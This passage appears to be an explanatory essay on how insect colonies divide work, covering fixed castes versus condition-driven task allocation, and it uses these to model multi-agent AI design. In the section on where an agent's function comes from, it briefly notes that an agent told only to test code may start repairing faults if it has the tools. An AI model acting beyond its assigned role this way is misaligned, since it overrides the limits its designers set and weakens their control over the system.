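# Division of labour in insect colonies as a model for multi-agent AI: fixed castes and behaviour set by conditions

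## How insect colonies and AI teams divide work

Colonies of ants, termites and some bees and wasps do many kinds of work at once, with no individual directing the rest. Biologists have long disagreed about how colonies divide this work. Engineers have often used these colonies as a model for groups of robots or AI programs that work together.

The red harvester ant, *Pogonomyrmex barbatus*, eats seeds and lives in American deserts, where a mature colony has about 10,000 workers. *Nest Entrance Architecture and the Regulation of Foraging Activity* (Gordon, 2025) reconstructs a typical summer morning using excavations, a camera probe inside working nests and earlier experiments in New Mexico. Soon after sunrise, patrollers come out, walk around the colony's feeding area and go back in. Their safe return prompts the foragers to leave, and ten to thirty returning patrollers can bring out hundreds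 of foragers in one wave. Each forager searches until it finds a seed, carries it home and drops it in or near a chamber a few centimetres below the surface, where other ants take over. The forager often leaves again within a minute or two. When Gordon put millet beside one colony's trail at 6:55, the ants had brought it all into the nest by 7:15 and had moved the last of it from the entrance tunnel to the chamber below by 7:20. Sorters make piles of seeds to be stored deeper in the nest and piles of refuse to be taken outside. Nest maintenance workers reopen the entrance if a flood or a rival species has blocked it, and they carry out refuse when foraging stops, at about eleven on a clear day. By then, other workers have carried larvae and pupae up to warm chambers under the edge of the mound.

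Researchers marked ants working outside the nest and found that they tended to come out and do the same job the next day. But the number of ants foraging depends on conditions that morning. A forager waiting in the entrance chamber is more likely to leave the more often it meets others returning with food, and if none returns for eight minutes, it tends to go deeper into the nest. The ants' tendency to repeat a job illustrates division of labour, in which members of a group differ consistently in the tasks they perform, whatever the cause. The changing number of foragers illustrates task allocation, the process that adjusts how many workers are doing each task at a given time.

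A colony could have a strong division of labour and little task allocation, or the reverse. If every worker kept one job for life, the division of labour would be as sharp as possible, yet the colony might still respond to a good seed crop by sending out more of its idle foragers. If every worker took up whatever job was nearest, labour could follow need quite closely with hardly any lasting difference between ants. Gordon, who introduced the term "task allocation", would drop "division of labour" altogether (*From division of labor to the collective behavior of social insects*, 2015). Both terms are useful as long as "division of labour" refers only to the pattern and not to its cause. Similarly, "specialist" should mean only a worker that concentrates on few tasks, whether or not it does them better than others.

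### Queens, workers and the word "caste"

Harvester ants are eusocial, which means they live in colonies with overlapping generations, share the care of the young, and split into individuals that reproduce and workers that mostly do not. In *Larger colony sizes favour greater division of labour between queens and workers*, Turner, Bell-Roberts and colleagues (2026) classified 546 ant species by which offspring their workers are born physically able to produce. They found completely sterile workers in only 42% of the species. In another 47%, workers can produce sons but not daughters, because male ants hatch from unfertilised eggs and a worker that cannot mate can still lay these. In the remaining 11%, workers can produce both.

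Biologists often use "division of labour" for the split between queens and workers as well as for the way workers share foraging, nursing and building, which can cause confusion. A larva develops into either a queen or a worker, with physical differences such as functioning ovaries. Gordon points out that what a worker does, by contrast, can change from moment to moment. The sharing of tasks among workers is the part relevant to teams of robots and AI programs, which also have to divide many jobs among many members.

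Researchers use the word "caste" in three ways, according to *Large deformation diffeomorphic mapping of 3D shape variation* (Imirzian, Püffel and colleagues, 2024). Some use it for a set of individuals with the same body form, some for a set that performs the same task for extended periods, and others only for a set that meets both conditions. Weaver ants meet both, since their small workers specialise in jobs inside the colony while the large ones forage and build the nest, according to *Task allocation in a cooperative society*.

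Two papers on the Florida carpenter ant use "caste" in different senses. *Age and Task Modulate Olfactory Sensitivity in the Florida Carpenter Ant* divides workers by body into smaller "minors", which do most of the routine work, and larger "majors", which seem specialised for defence. *Time-course RNASeq of Camponotus floridanus forager and nurse ant brains* divides them into foragers and nurses, and the researchers identified foragers by catching ants repeatedly outside the nest. Two biologists could therefore agree on all the facts about these ants and still disagree about whether one can change caste. An adult major can't in the first sense, because it keeps its body, but a nurse does in the second sense when it takes up foraging.

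Counts of castes go wrong in the same way. *Revising the Superorganism* treats honey bee nurses as one of several worker castes, although these are stages in a worker's life. Bell-Roberts, Turner and colleagues (2024), in *Larger colony sizes favoured the evolution of more worker castes in ants*, count only physical castes, which development fixes irreversibly. Honey bee workers form a single caste by that definition. Gordon traces the looser usage to the entomologist E. O. Wilson, whose 1968 chart of ant workers divided each body type into age periods and treated every period as a separate caste.

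Using the word "caste" only for physical differences removes most of the confusion. A morphological caste is a group of colony members set apart by body size or shape, like the carpenter ant's majors. Biologists can still disagree about where one such group ends, and for leaf-cutter ants, whose workers vary enormously in size, published counts run from one form to five. Imirzian and colleagues scanned the heads and jaws of 20 workers from one colony of *Atta vollenweideri*, the heaviest of them more than a hundred times the weight of the lightest, and compared their shapes after correcting for size. They found two forms. One belonged to the smallest workers, which weigh under a milligram and rarely leave the nest. The other belonged to all the larger workers, except a few of one to two milligrams that combined features of both. These forms did not match the common division of leaf-cutters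 into small, medium and large. Twenty ants from a single colony cannot settle the question for the whole genus, but they show how easily a size class can be mistaken for a caste.

Most ants have no such groups. Gordon counts about 276 of 326 ant genera (groups of closely related species), or roughly 85%, in which workers are alike in form, though the 276 comes from a personal communication. *Endoreduplication underlies body size variation in monomorphic ants* (Okrutniak, Jabłońska and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of 75% of genera. Bell-Roberts and colleagues counted species and found one physical worker caste in 76% of 699 species and two to four in the rest. Some disagreement is to be expected, because worker sizes vary almost continuously in many species with recognised castes, and researchers have to decide where one caste ends and the next begins.

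Ant workers differ in size even in species without worker castes. Okrutniak and colleagues report that the largest and smallest workers' heads differ by about 44% in *Formica fusca*, and that the largest workers are the most likely to forage in *Leptothorax longispinosus*. Imirzian and colleagues note that ant workers may perform more than 40 tasks, yet nobody has reported more than four or five worker castes in any species. So even in colonies whose workers have very different bodies, those differences cannot fully explain which workers do which tasks.

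### Work by age

In many colonies without distinct worker forms, workers tend to move from one set of tasks to another as they grow older, a pattern called age polyethism. The honey bee is the standard example. According to *Honeybee Colony Thermoregulation*, a worker cleans cells for the first three days of adult life, nurses larvae from day 4 to day 12, processes food and maintains the nest from day 13 to day 20, and forages after that. Adult workers live for four to seven weeks in the active season, so a bee may spend half her life or more indoors before she starts foraging, the work that exposes her to the most danger.

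That ordering has a plausible logic. Khajehnejad, García and Meyer (2025), in *Age polyethism can emerge from social learning*, observe that the most dangerous jobs fall to the workers with the least life left, and that injured workers, who also have poor survival prospects, start foraging early. But in some ant species, older workers are better at brood care than the young workers who usually do it, so each age group does not necessarily do the job it is best at.

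The timetable is also much looser than the list of days suggests. If the young nest bees disappear, foragers return to indoor work, the younger ones most readily. Workers can speed up, delay or reverse the usual sequence when the colony's health, food supply or age structure changes, as *Behavioral genetics and genomics* describes. Smith, Davidson and colleagues (2022), in *Behavioral variation across the days and lives of honey bees*, tracked more than 4,100 bees through a summer and found that individuals differed consistently over their whole lives, even as bees generally moved from brood care to foraging. Another tracking project, *Social networks predict the life and death of honey bees*, summarised each bee's contacts with her nestmates as a single daily number, which predicted her task better than her age did, up to a week ahead.

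The pace of maturation also differs between species. In *Variation in behavioural maturation in tropical honey bees*, Unnikrishnan, Bais and colleagues (2026) found that in Bengaluru, workers of the dwarf honey bee *Apis florea* matured more slowly than those of *Apis cerana* and varied more in the age at which they began to forage. The behavioural comparison used two colonies of each species, because most of the others flew off before the observations were finished.

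A bee's age therefore predicts her current task fairly well, but it is a poor guide to what she would do if the colony changed. The usual order of tasks may be a built-in programme that emergencies override, or it may result from conditions that bees usually meet in the same order as they age. Workers in the same conditions may also differ in their response thresholds, meaning how strong a signal it takes to set them to work.

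### Where an AI agent's function comes from

*Costs of task allocation with local feedback* (Radeva, Dornhaus and colleagues, 2017) applies the term "task allocation" to ant colonies, developing embryos and cloud computing. Its examples range from a car, whose parts each have a single unchangeable function, to the simple alga *Gonium*, whose cells process whatever nutrients they encounter and are all equally likely to reproduce. Most biological systems and many engineered ones fall in between. For insects, the paper divides the mechanism into the traits that predispose an individual to certain tasks and the rules by which it selects one at a given moment, a division that also works for machines. "Selects" means only that some procedure leads to the task and does not imply free will.

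A multi-agent system consists of several AI programs or robots that act separately and affect one another's work. The robots might move stock around a warehouse. The programs might be language-model agents, which are large language models (programs trained on a great deal of text to produce more of it) set to pursue a task over many steps, usually with tools and memory. In a team writing software, one agent may draw up the plan, a second write the code and a third test it. A designer can fix this division of work in advance in at least five places, listed here from hardest to easiest to change.

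| Where the function is fixed | How it limits or steers the agent | What a change requires |
|---|---|---|
| Robot hardware | A robot with a gripper can lift boxes; one with only a camera can inspect them | New parts or a new machine, for every robot concerned |
| Model weights, the numbers that training adjusts | Extra training on code review makes a model more apt to review well | Training data, computing time and fresh testing |
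| Tools and permissions | An agent without write access to the code cannot edit it | Programming for a new tool; a line of configuration to grant or withdraw an old one |
| Message format | A reviewer that can return only "accept" or "reject" cannot send back a rewritten version | Matching edits to the programs that send and read the messages |
| Prompt, the instructions in the model's input | The text tells the agent that it is the tester | New wording, even while the work is under way |

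The order is clear at the ends but less certain in the middle. Withdrawing a permission can be quicker than changing a message format that a dozen agents depend on, and training a small add-on to a model's weights takes far less computation than retraining the whole model. Unlike an ant's body, a trained specialist's weights can be copied with almost no effort, though running each copy still takes computing time.

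How hard a function is to change does not determine how strictly it limits what a worker does. A soldier ant's function is both hard to change and strictly limiting, because an adult cannot exchange its jaws and cannot work without them. In software, withdrawing a permission takes only a moment, yet the agent cannot do what is forbidden as long as the surrounding program enforces the rule. A prompt is just as quick to change but limits the agent less strictly. An agent instructed to test code may start repairing the faults it finds if it has the tools to do so.

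An assigned role is a function that an agent receives before the work begins, through its prompt, training, tools or message format. A self-chosen role is one that the agent takes up during the work in response to what it observes. For example, the agents in a software team might share a list of unfinished jobs that they can all read and edit. Each agent picks a job, marks it as taken and later marks it as done, and the next agent to read the list chooses from the jobs still open. This is stigmergy, the biologists' term for coordination through traces left in a shared environment, such as an ant's scent trail. The agents may all have the same prompt, telling them to take the most urgent open job, which sets how they choose a role but not which role each one takes.

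To assign fixed roles well, a designer must forecast how much of each kind of work there will be, because a team with three testers and one programmer keeps that split even when the programming piles up. Agents that choose their own tasks don't need a forecast, but they need a way to find out what needs doing. In Radeva and colleagues' mathematical model of a colony of identical workers, the speed of allocation depended heavily on whether workers could quickly sense demand for tasks they were not already doing. Every bee in an overheating nest can feel the heat, but only ants near a hole in the nest wall may know about it. An agent that reads a complete and current job list is like the bee, and one that sees only its own messages is more like an ant far from the hole.

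## The case that castes are built for their tasks

A colony that rears soldiers feeds them weeks before any enemy arrives. In the 1960s E. O. Wilson began to work out when rearing them benefits the colony, a line of study he called caste ergonomics. He later developed it with George Oster, a mathematical modeller. In *Caste and Ecology in the Social Insects*, Oster and Wilson (1978) argue that natural selection has fitted the mix of workers in a colony to many needs at once, including those set by the food and enemies around the nest.

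The argument depends on who reproduces. Workers leave few offspring or none, so their genes reach the next generation mainly through the young queens and males their colony rears. A gene that gives some workers heavy jaws can spread even if those workers never breed, as long as colonies that have them send out more young queens and males than colonies that don't. Selection on workers' bodies therefore acts through the success of whole colonies.

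A worker whose body suits a task should do it more efficiently. Imirzian and colleagues mention turtle ants, whose large workers block the nest entrance with their heads, and *Eciton* army ants, whose large workers have greatly enlarged jaws for piercing. A small worker could not learn to do either job. Gordon points out that in Adam Smith's account of human specialisation, people improve at a trade by practising it and lose less time changing jobs. A soldier ant, by contrast, has its advantage from the start of adult life. The number of soldiers a colony rears can vary, and Oster and Wilson expected selection to tune it. Where more foraging benefits colonies, for example, they should evolve to rear a larger share of specialised foragers.

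### The cheapest workforce

The models are meant to find the workforce that gets every necessary task done with the least energy. That energy includes the food needed to rear each worker and keep her alive. Deaths add to the total, since a colony that loses foragers has to rear replacements. Hölldobler and Wilson (1990) note in *The Ants* that Oster and Wilson counted the risk of death as part of this energy total rather than as a constraint.

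A simplified version shows where the predictions come from. Suppose a task needs *d* units of work a day. A worker with a certain body does *p* units a day and uses *c* units of energy a day, including the energy used to rear her, averaged over her life. The colony needs *d*/*p* such workers, and together they use *cd*/*p* units of energy a day. Since *d* is the same whichever workers do the job, the body that uses the least energy for the task is the one with the lowest *c*/*p*. Repeating the calculation for each task gives the workforce that uses the least energy overall.

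If the body that uses the fewest resources is different for every task, the colony should have one caste per task. If one body uses the fewest resources for several tasks, the colony should have fewer castes than tasks, and it should never have more. The ratio of castes follows from *d*/*p*, so a caste should be common if its task takes a lot of work and rare if its members are very good at it. If soldiers became twice as effective without using more resources, they would become half as numerous, so a scarce caste may still be important to the colony.

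The prediction about the number of castes fits ants poorly if taken literally, because ants have far more tasks than worker castes. The early models were little help. Wilson conceded in 1976 that they used an imaginary number of castes, because nobody had established the exact number for a real species. Imirzian and colleagues suggest that differences in size alone may be enough to suit workers to different tasks, so a colony would not need a separate developmental programme for each task.

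Sudd and Franks (1987), in *The Behavioural Ecology of Ants*, offer another explanation, which is that cooperation and the value of generalist workers would both weaken selection for further castes. By cooperating, ordinary workers can do jobs that might otherwise need a special body. Teams of *Eciton burchelli* workers, for example, carry prey so large that the same ants could not carry the pieces if it were divided among them. A workforce of generalists also helps a colony through a crisis.

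### A worked example of generalists and specialists

A hypothetical colony helps show the effect of changing needs. It has two tasks, foraging and nursing, which need 60 and 40 units of work a day. A generalist does 1 unit a day at either task. A specialist does 1.5 units at her own task and 0.5 at the other, and every worker takes the same resources to support. The colony needs 100 generalists. With specialists, it needs 40 foragers (60 ÷ 1.5) and 26.7 nurses (40 ÷ 1.5), or 66.7 workers, which is one third fewer.

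Now keep the 66.7 specialists and let the demand for foraging fall to *a* units, while nursing rises to 100 − *a* so that the total is still 100. Foraging now occupies only 2*a*/3 of the foragers. The nurses still do 40 units of nursing. The spare foragers, 40 − 2*a*/3 of them, turn to nursing at half a unit each and add 20 − *a*/3. Total output is therefore

*a* + 40 + 20 − *a*/3 = 60 + 2*a*/3.

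The same number of generalists would do 66.7 units whatever the mix, so they do better than the specialists only when *a* is below 10. The last column of the table shows what would happen if specialists could do only their own task.

| Demand for foraging (*a*) | 66.7 generalists | 66.7 specialists | 66.7 specialists unable to switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 66.7 | 100 | 100 |
| 30 | 66.7 | 80 | 70 |
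| 10 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 50 |
| 0 | 66.7 | 60 | 40 |

Demand for foraging has to fall by more than five sixths before the generalists outperform the specialists. If specialists cannot switch tasks, this happens much sooner, at 26.7 units. A rise in demand for foraging never favours the generalists in this example, because most of the specialists are already foragers. Even if the colony needed only foraging, the 66.7 specialists would do 73.3 units of it.

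The assumption that specialists and generalists require equal resources matters just as much. If a specialist required one and a half times the resources of a generalist, a colony could support only 66.7 specialists in place of 100 generalists, and it would gain nothing even when demand was as expected. Real ants differ greatly in weight, so a fair test of the theory has to compare the work an ant does with the resources her body requires.

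### Which leaf-cutters cut most cheaply

Wilson (1980), in *Caste and Division of Labor in Leaf-Cutter Ants*, made that comparison in *Atta sexdens*, a species whose workers have heads from 0.6 to 5.4 mm wide. He set out in advance three things that selection might have favoured. If safety from predators mattered most, the cutters should be either the smallest ants able to cut leaves, because their columns could be inconspicuous, or large soldiers able to fight off attackers. If speed mattered most, they should be the fastest cutters. If energy mattered most, they should be the ants that cut the most leaf for the energy spent on them.

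The experiments used one laboratory colony from Guyana, about eight years old, with some 7,000 workers. Each morning, as the foragers came out onto a platform, Wilson removed all but those of a single size. He called the result a "pseudomutant" because the colony was temporarily sending out the kind of workforce a mutation might have produced. He then gave the ants ten small discs of either rose petal or tough rhododendron leaf and recorded their work for 15 minutes.

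An ant's speed while cutting rose roughly in proportion to the width of her head. The largest ants rarely cut leaves, however, because they are too heavy for the amount they can cut. By Wilson's measurements, doubling the width of the head multiplies an ant's dry weight by about six. Very small ants are light, but those with heads narrower than about 1.6 mm could not cut rhododendron, so the size that cuts fastest for its weight should lie in between. As a rough check, if cutting speed is zero at 1.6 mm and rises in a straight line from there, speed divided by weight is highest at a head width of about 2.6 mm.

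In Wilson's measurements, ants with heads 2.2 to 2.6 mm wide cut rhododendron leaves most efficiently. In the undisturbed colony, the most common head width among ants cutting these leaves was 2.2 to 2.4 mm, compared with only 0.8 mm in the nest as a whole. Wilson got nearly the same result whether he measured efficiency against an ant's oxygen consumption or its body weight. He estimated that the actual size differed from the ideal by no more than about 10% of the species' size range.

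He also asked whether evolution could easily have done better. Cutting speed depends on the shape of the head and jaws. He thought this shape would be hard to change, but that an ant's attraction to leaves and readiness to start cutting should evolve more easily. So he recalculated the results assuming that ants of every size were fully attracted to leaves and always ready to cut. The best size moved only to 2.6–2.8 mm, and he concluded that the species was at or very near a local optimum.

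This is a good match, given how many sizes of ant the colony could have sent out. Wild ants fit it too. In each of four samples of leaf-cutting *A. sexdens* from Panama, the most common head width was 2.2 mm. But the theory was compared with results for more than one plant material, which gave it more than one chance to match. The match was close for rhododendron and looser for petals, and Wilson gave rhododendron more weight partly because a colleague had told him that wild colonies mostly collect leaves that are at least moderately tough. He also could not measure death rates in nature. He judged them a minor factor because foragers in the laboratory lived long and seemed to die at similar rates whatever their size, but this is weak evidence about death rates in a forest full of predators.

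Gordon draws a different lesson from the same experiment by comparing ants of three sizes. Ants with 2.2 mm heads were typical cutters of hard leaves, ants with 3.1 mm heads sometimes cut them, and ants with 1.1 mm heads never did in the undisturbed colony. When each size worked alone, Gordon reports, the large and small ants were equally inefficient, cutting about 0.01 mg less leaf per milligram of ant per minute than the 2.2 mm ants. If inefficiency kept the small ants from cutting, it should have kept the large ants from cutting too.

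Wilson's text suggests a simpler reason for the difference. If the minimum head width for cutting rhododendron is 1.6 mm, ants with 1.1 mm heads should have been physically unable to cut it. That is hard to reconcile with Gordon's account of them as merely slow. The large ants are still a puzzle for anyone who expects perfect optimisation, but less of a problem for Wilson's claim, which was about the most common size of cutter and allowed for some error.

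### Soldiers against fire ants

The advantage of a special body is more obvious in a fight. *Pheidole dentata*, a woodland ant of the southern United States, has minors and majors, like the Florida carpenter ant, and its majors have large heads and powerful jaws. Wilson (1976), in *The Organization of Colony Defense in the Ant Pheidole dentata Mayr*, recorded 155 single combats between these ants and minor workers of the fire ant *Solenopsis geminata*. The majors crippled or killed the fire ant and came away unhurt in 60 of 83 fights, against 11 of 72 for the minors. The fire ant crippled or killed its opponent and came away unhurt in 4 of the fights with majors and 36 of those with minors. Majors also stayed longer in the battle area. In one typical episode, 30 majors stayed in a small square around the fire ants for an average of 70 seconds, and 30 minors for an average of 17 seconds.

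Majors make up only 8 to 20% of the workers in most nests, and they depend on the minors to bring them to the enemy. A minor that has touched a fire ant runs back to the nest, dragging the tip of her abdomen to lay a scent trail, and a single fire ant is often enough to bring out ten or more majors. No one has seen majors lay trails, and Wilson found none of the trail substance in the glands he tested.

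A quick response matters because a fire ant colony often has more than 100,000 workers and a *Pheidole* colony only several thousand. In one laboratory war, fire ants killed every adult *Pheidole*, including the queen, within 65 minutes. It is therefore easier to see how fighting ability could affect a colony's survival than how a small difference in cutting speed could.

However, the combat figures do not account for the food needed to rear each ant. Majors won outright nearly five times as often as minors, but they are also bigger, and Wilson did not calculate victories per milligram of ant as he later did with leaves. If a major took five times as much food to rear as a minor, the colony would get about as many victories for its food by rearing minors, though it would lose many more ants. Even so, McGregor, Uslu and colleagues (2024), in *Targeted worker removal reveals a lack of flexibility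 in brood transport specialisation*, treat these majors as one of the clearest examples of specialists that do their job better. They found such clear examples only in ants whose workers differ greatly in body form. The link between specialisation and efficiency is much less clear where workers look alike.

### From efficiency to reproduction

Caste ergonomics is a theory about evolution, so it needs evidence that colonies with the right castes leave more descendants, not only that some ants are good at their jobs. Gordon objects that nobody has shown this for the leaf-cutters. Slower cutting might mean fewer leaf fragments for the fungus that the ants grow, less fungus for the larvae and fewer new ants. But it might not reduce the number of new ants if, for instance, the fungus already had more leaves than it could use. Gordon adds that in most ant genera the workers are similar in form,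 so physical differences cannot explain how specialisation evolved in ants generally.

In *Division of labor is not a process or a misleading concept*, Jeanne (2016) compares this last point to saying that eye spots on moths' wings cannot have evolved for defence because most moths have none. Jeanne says that if Gordon has another testable explanation for why some species have workers of different sizes, she should propose it. Jeanne also cites several studies that link worker size or caste to better performance, including Porter and Tschinkel's *Fire Ant Polymorphism* (1985).

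The comparison with moths is fair, because the rarity of worker castes limits how many species the theory can explain but does not count against it in the species that have them. Jeanne's other reply is weaker, because it relies on better performance at a task, which Gordon accepts may not lead to more offspring. Porter and Tschinkel themselves remarked that much of sociobiology assumed, with relatively little quantitative evidence, that social organisation increases colony fitness. Oster and Wilson knew that their method was open to question, and their book includes a chapter called *A Critique of Optimization Theory in Evolutionary Biology*.

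Researchers can also test the theory by checking whether colonies rear castes in the proportions it predicts. Walker and Stamps (1986) did so in *A Test of Optimal Caste Ratio Theory* with *Camponotus impressus*, whose majors guard the nest while its minors forage. Oster and Wilson's models predicted that a graph of soldiers against workers would curve one way in the breeding season and the opposite way outside it. Field censuses supported both predictions. Predicting such a reversal is a demanding test, and the result is among the better evidence for the theory, although a count of workers cannot show that colonies with other ratios would have reproduced less.

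Experiments on what colonies rear have given less clear results. When Wilson cut colonies of the leaf-cutter *Atta cephalotes* from about 10,000 workers to fewer than 250, they then reared workers of the sizes typical of a small colony. Sudd and Franks see this as efficient, since it should let the colony regrow as fast as possible, but they note that the colonies may simply have returned to a fixed programme of growth. *Pheidole dentata* colonies did not rear majors any faster during 19 weeks of exposure to fire ants, even though that is more than three times as long as a major takes to develop.

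That result is consistent with Oster and Wilson's argument, because selection could set the ratio over many generations without any colony adjusting it to current danger. But it means a colony can go on rearing the same proportion of soldiers after its need for them has changed. In the short term, the colony relies on changes in behaviour, such as majors taking up nursing when minors are scarce. *Pheidole* colonies also differ widely in their ratios, and each returns to its own ratio after losing workers. If one ratio were much better than the rest, selection should have narrowed those differences, unless the colonies had faced different conditions.

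Gordon's example of a failed prediction comes from *Trachymyrmex septentrionalis*, a smaller relative of the leaf-cutters that also grows fungus. If selection fits the workforce to local conditions, populations in different places should have different mixes of worker sizes, and the mix should affect how well colonies reproduce. Beshers and Traniello (1994, *The Adaptiveness of Worker Demography in the Attine Ant Trachymyrmex-Septentrionalis*) dug up colonies in Florida and on Long Island, New York, shortly before the mating flights, when they could count the young queens and males as well as the workers.

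The findings were more mixed than Gordon's summary, which reports no effect of the kind the theory predicts. Long Island colonies had larger workers and a wider range of sizes than Florida colonies. Variation in worker size was related to fitness in both populations, and colony size did not account for the relationship. This is closer to the evidence Gordon asks for than anything in the leaf-cutting experiments, although it is a correlation.

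Beshers and Traniello's explanation for the difference in worker sizes poses a difficulty for caste ergonomics. They thought that the Long Island ants were probably adapted to survive the winter and the Florida ants possibly to grow quickly, so the difference may have had little to do with how workers shared tasks. Their follow-up, *Polyethism and the Adaptiveness of Worker Size Variation in the Attine Ant* (1996), also suggests this. Workers in both populations divided tasks in the same way, by age and only weakly by size, even though the Long Island colonies had the wider range of body sizes.

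## The case that conditions decide what a worker does

The *Trachymyrmex* colonies on Long Island had a different mix of body sizes from those in Florida, yet both populations divided their work in the same way. To explain this, Gordon would start with each worker's surroundings. She thinks biologists should ask how an ant comes to be foraging at this moment rather than what makes it a forager, because an ant is a forager while it forages, just as she is a professor while she does a professor's work.

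Gordon accepts that an ant that forages today will probably forage tomorrow. In her account, the ant keeps foraging because it stays in a situation that makes foraging likely, and that situation also affects its hormones and gene activity. She compares a colony to a freeway at rush hour, where standard working hours explain the traffic jam without reference to each driver's life history.

The comparison works well for the number of cars on the road but less well for which cars are there, since that depends on where each driver lives and works. Biologists likewise have to explain both how many ants forage and which ones do, and Gordon's evidence is strongest on the number of foragers.

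### Chefs and janitors

Gordon contrasts division of labour with what computer scientists call a distributed process. Each part follows rules for responding to local conditions, without needing information about the state of the whole. The parts are interchangeable, so if one fails to finish a job, another can take over with the same chance of success.

Gordon's example is a restaurant with 20 chefs that needs only 15 to make dinner. If a few chefs stay home, the others can cover for them. This is ordinary redundancy, and it works even though every chef is a specialist. But the janitor can't replace a missing chef. In a distributed process, janitors would sometimes cook and chefs would sometimes clean. Gordon admits that this might not make a great restaurant, but says it has worked extremely well for social insects.

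She also thinks Oster and Wilson credited specialists with an advantage that doesn't depend on them. A colony finishes sooner if some ants forage while others nurse than if all of them forage first and nurse afterwards. But this only requires different ants to do the two jobs at the same time, and they could swap jobs the next day.

The assumption that workers are fully interchangeable is a strong one. It fails for *Pheidole dentata*, whose minors won few of their fights with fire ants. It is more plausible for the red harvester ant, whose workers have similar bodies and usually do several jobs in a lifetime.

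### What happened when Gordon disturbed one job

Gordon's research on these ants grew out of her failure to repeat an experiment by Wilson. He had put oleic acid, a chemical present in dead ants, on live harvester ants, and their nestmates carried them to the refuse pile. Ketcham (2018) recounts in *Task Allocation and the Logic of Research Questions* that Gordon later learned from Wilson that he had chilled the ants to make them easier to handle. She concluded that the response to the chemical depended on what the ants were doing, and began to ask what determined their activity.

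In the 1980s Gordon studied the four jobs that harvester ants do outside the nest: foraging, patrolling, nest maintenance and midden work, which means sorting the refuse pile. According to a grant summary on Grantome, the ants do these jobs in a predictable daily sequence, which Gordon called the colony's "daily round".

Before Gordon intervened, the ants were divided into groups by task rather than switching jobs at random. Gordon and Hölldobler (1987) describe three groups in a mature colony: one for nest maintenance, one for foraging and one for both patrolling and midden work. Gordon had already looked for lasting roles in a related species in *The Persistence of Role in Exterior Workers of the Harvester Ant*, taking the word "role" from Oster and Wilson.

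She colour-marked ants by the job they were doing, such as green for foragers and blue for nest cleaners, according to Stanford University News Service's *Collective intelligence*. She then made a mess for the nest maintenance workers to clear or put out extra food. Stanford Magazine's *Life in the Colonies* (2002) adds that she scattered toothpicks on mounds, blocked foraging trails and removed ants. After each change, she could count the ants at every job and look for ants whose colour no longer matched their work.

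The toothpicks brought out more nest maintenance workers, as expected, but the number of foragers fell even though nobody had interfered with them. The marked ants help explain this drop. In *Dynamics of task switching in harvester ants* (1989), Gordon found that ants in mature colonies changed jobs only in certain directions.

| Job that needed more workers | Where the extra workers came from |
|---|---|
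| Foraging, after she put out food | Nest maintenance, patrolling and midden work |
| Patrolling, after a disturbance | Nest maintenance |
| Nest maintenance, after she put out toothpicks | Younger ants from inside the nest |

Foragers did not move to other jobs, so when the toothpicks appeared and foraging fell, the missing foragers had stayed in the nest. A colony can therefore do more or less of a job without any ant changing jobs, because more or fewer of the ants that do that job become active. Gordon treats this as a central part of task allocation, and a list of which ants belong to which group would not show it.

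Ketcham also points to Gordon's finding that when she disturbed more than one group at once, the total change in behaviour was greater than the sum of the changes when she disturbed each group alone. Suppose that one disturbance alone moves 10 ants and another alone moves 20. If the groups worked independently, both together should move 30, but Gordon's result corresponds to more than 30.

Colony age also mattered. Young colonies reacted more erratically, while older colonies more reliably increased their foraging after repeated disturbances. Harvester ant workers live only about a year, so an old colony's steadiness can't come from workers who remember earlier disturbances. Gordon suggests it comes from colony size, because ants in a larger colony may meet one another at different rates. Old colonies might also rear workers that respond differently, and comparing young and old colonies does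 not rule that out.

These results are strong evidence against a model in which a colony consists of separate crews, each responding only to its own job. They do not show that the workers are alike. The switches in the table went mostly one way, so a forager and a younger ant inside the nest responded differently to the same pile of toothpicks. This might be because they were in different places, or because ants' bodies change as they age.

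### How contacts send foragers out

When Stanford described these experiments in the early 1990s, Gordon did not know how an ant "decided" to change jobs, but she suspected that it depended on how often ants bumped into one another. Her later work found much of the mechanism for one decision, whether a forager leaves the nest.

Ants see poorly and smell with their antennae. A greasy layer of chemicals called cuticular hydrocarbons keeps an ant's body from drying out and carries its scent. In the Royal Society of Biology's *For the Greater Good*, Gordon explains that the desert sun changes the chemistry of this layer in ants that work outside, so they smell different. An ant that briefly touches another with its antennae can therefore pick up a sign of the other's recent work without the other having to signal anything.

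Michael Greene and Gordon tested this in 2003. They kept patrollers from returning to the nest and instead dropped in small glass beads coated with patrollers' hydrocarbons. Foragers came out as if the patrollers had returned. Beads coated with the hydrocarbons of nest maintenance workers did not have this effect. This is good evidence that the patrollers' scent itself prompts other workers to forage, because the beads had that scent but could not do anything else that a patroller does.

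Once foraging has begun, waiting foragers respond instead to contacts with returning foragers. This links the number of ants out foraging to the supply of seeds, without any ant having to know how much food there is. Suppose 100 foragers are out and an average trip takes 20 minutes, so five return each minute. If seeds become plentiful and trips take only 10 minutes, ten return each minute. The waiting ants then have twice as many contacts, and more of them leave. If seeds become scarce, trips get longer, contacts become rarer and fewer ants go out.

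Pinter-Wollman, Bala and colleagues (2013), in *Harvester ants use interactions to regulate forager activation and availability*, link contacts to whether an available forager leaves the nest and to how many foragers are available. Both concern ants that already forage. The mechanism explains very well how a colony increases or decreases foraging, but it doesn't by itself explain why a nest maintenance worker becomes a forager.

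Gordon and Mehdiabadi (1999), in *Encounter rate and task allocation in harvester ants*, addressed that question more directly by observing midden work. The more midden workers an ant met while away from the midden, the more time it spent on midden work. This is weaker evidence than the bead experiment, because an ant that was about to do midden work might already have been in places where it would meet midden workers.

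A recent experiment with another species gives further reason for caution about such correlations. In *Dwell Time Outperforms Social and Chemical Predictors of Behavioural Transitions in Ants*, Crosscombe, Horiguchi and colleagues (2026) filmed three colonies of *Pristomyrmex punctatus*, each with about 50 ants, for four hours and tried to predict when an ant would stop or start moving. They scored each predictor on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

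| Predictor | Score for stopping | Score for starting |
|---|---|---|
| Nearby ants (how many, whether they were resting, how they moved) | 0.53–0.60 | 0.65–0.72 |
| Dwell time (how long the ant had already been moving or resting) | 0.64–0.72 | 0.73–0.83 |

After the first second or so, the longer an ant had been in one state, the less likely it was to leave it. Crosscombe and colleagues warn that researchers could mistake this inertia for the influence of neighbours if their model leaves out how long each ant has been in its state. But they studied ants stopping and starting, not changing tasks. The arena had no food or brood, so the ants had little work to choose between. The neighbours also did not differ by job, as patrollers and foragers do, so the experiment did not test the contacts that Gordon describes.

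### Which colonies leave more descendants

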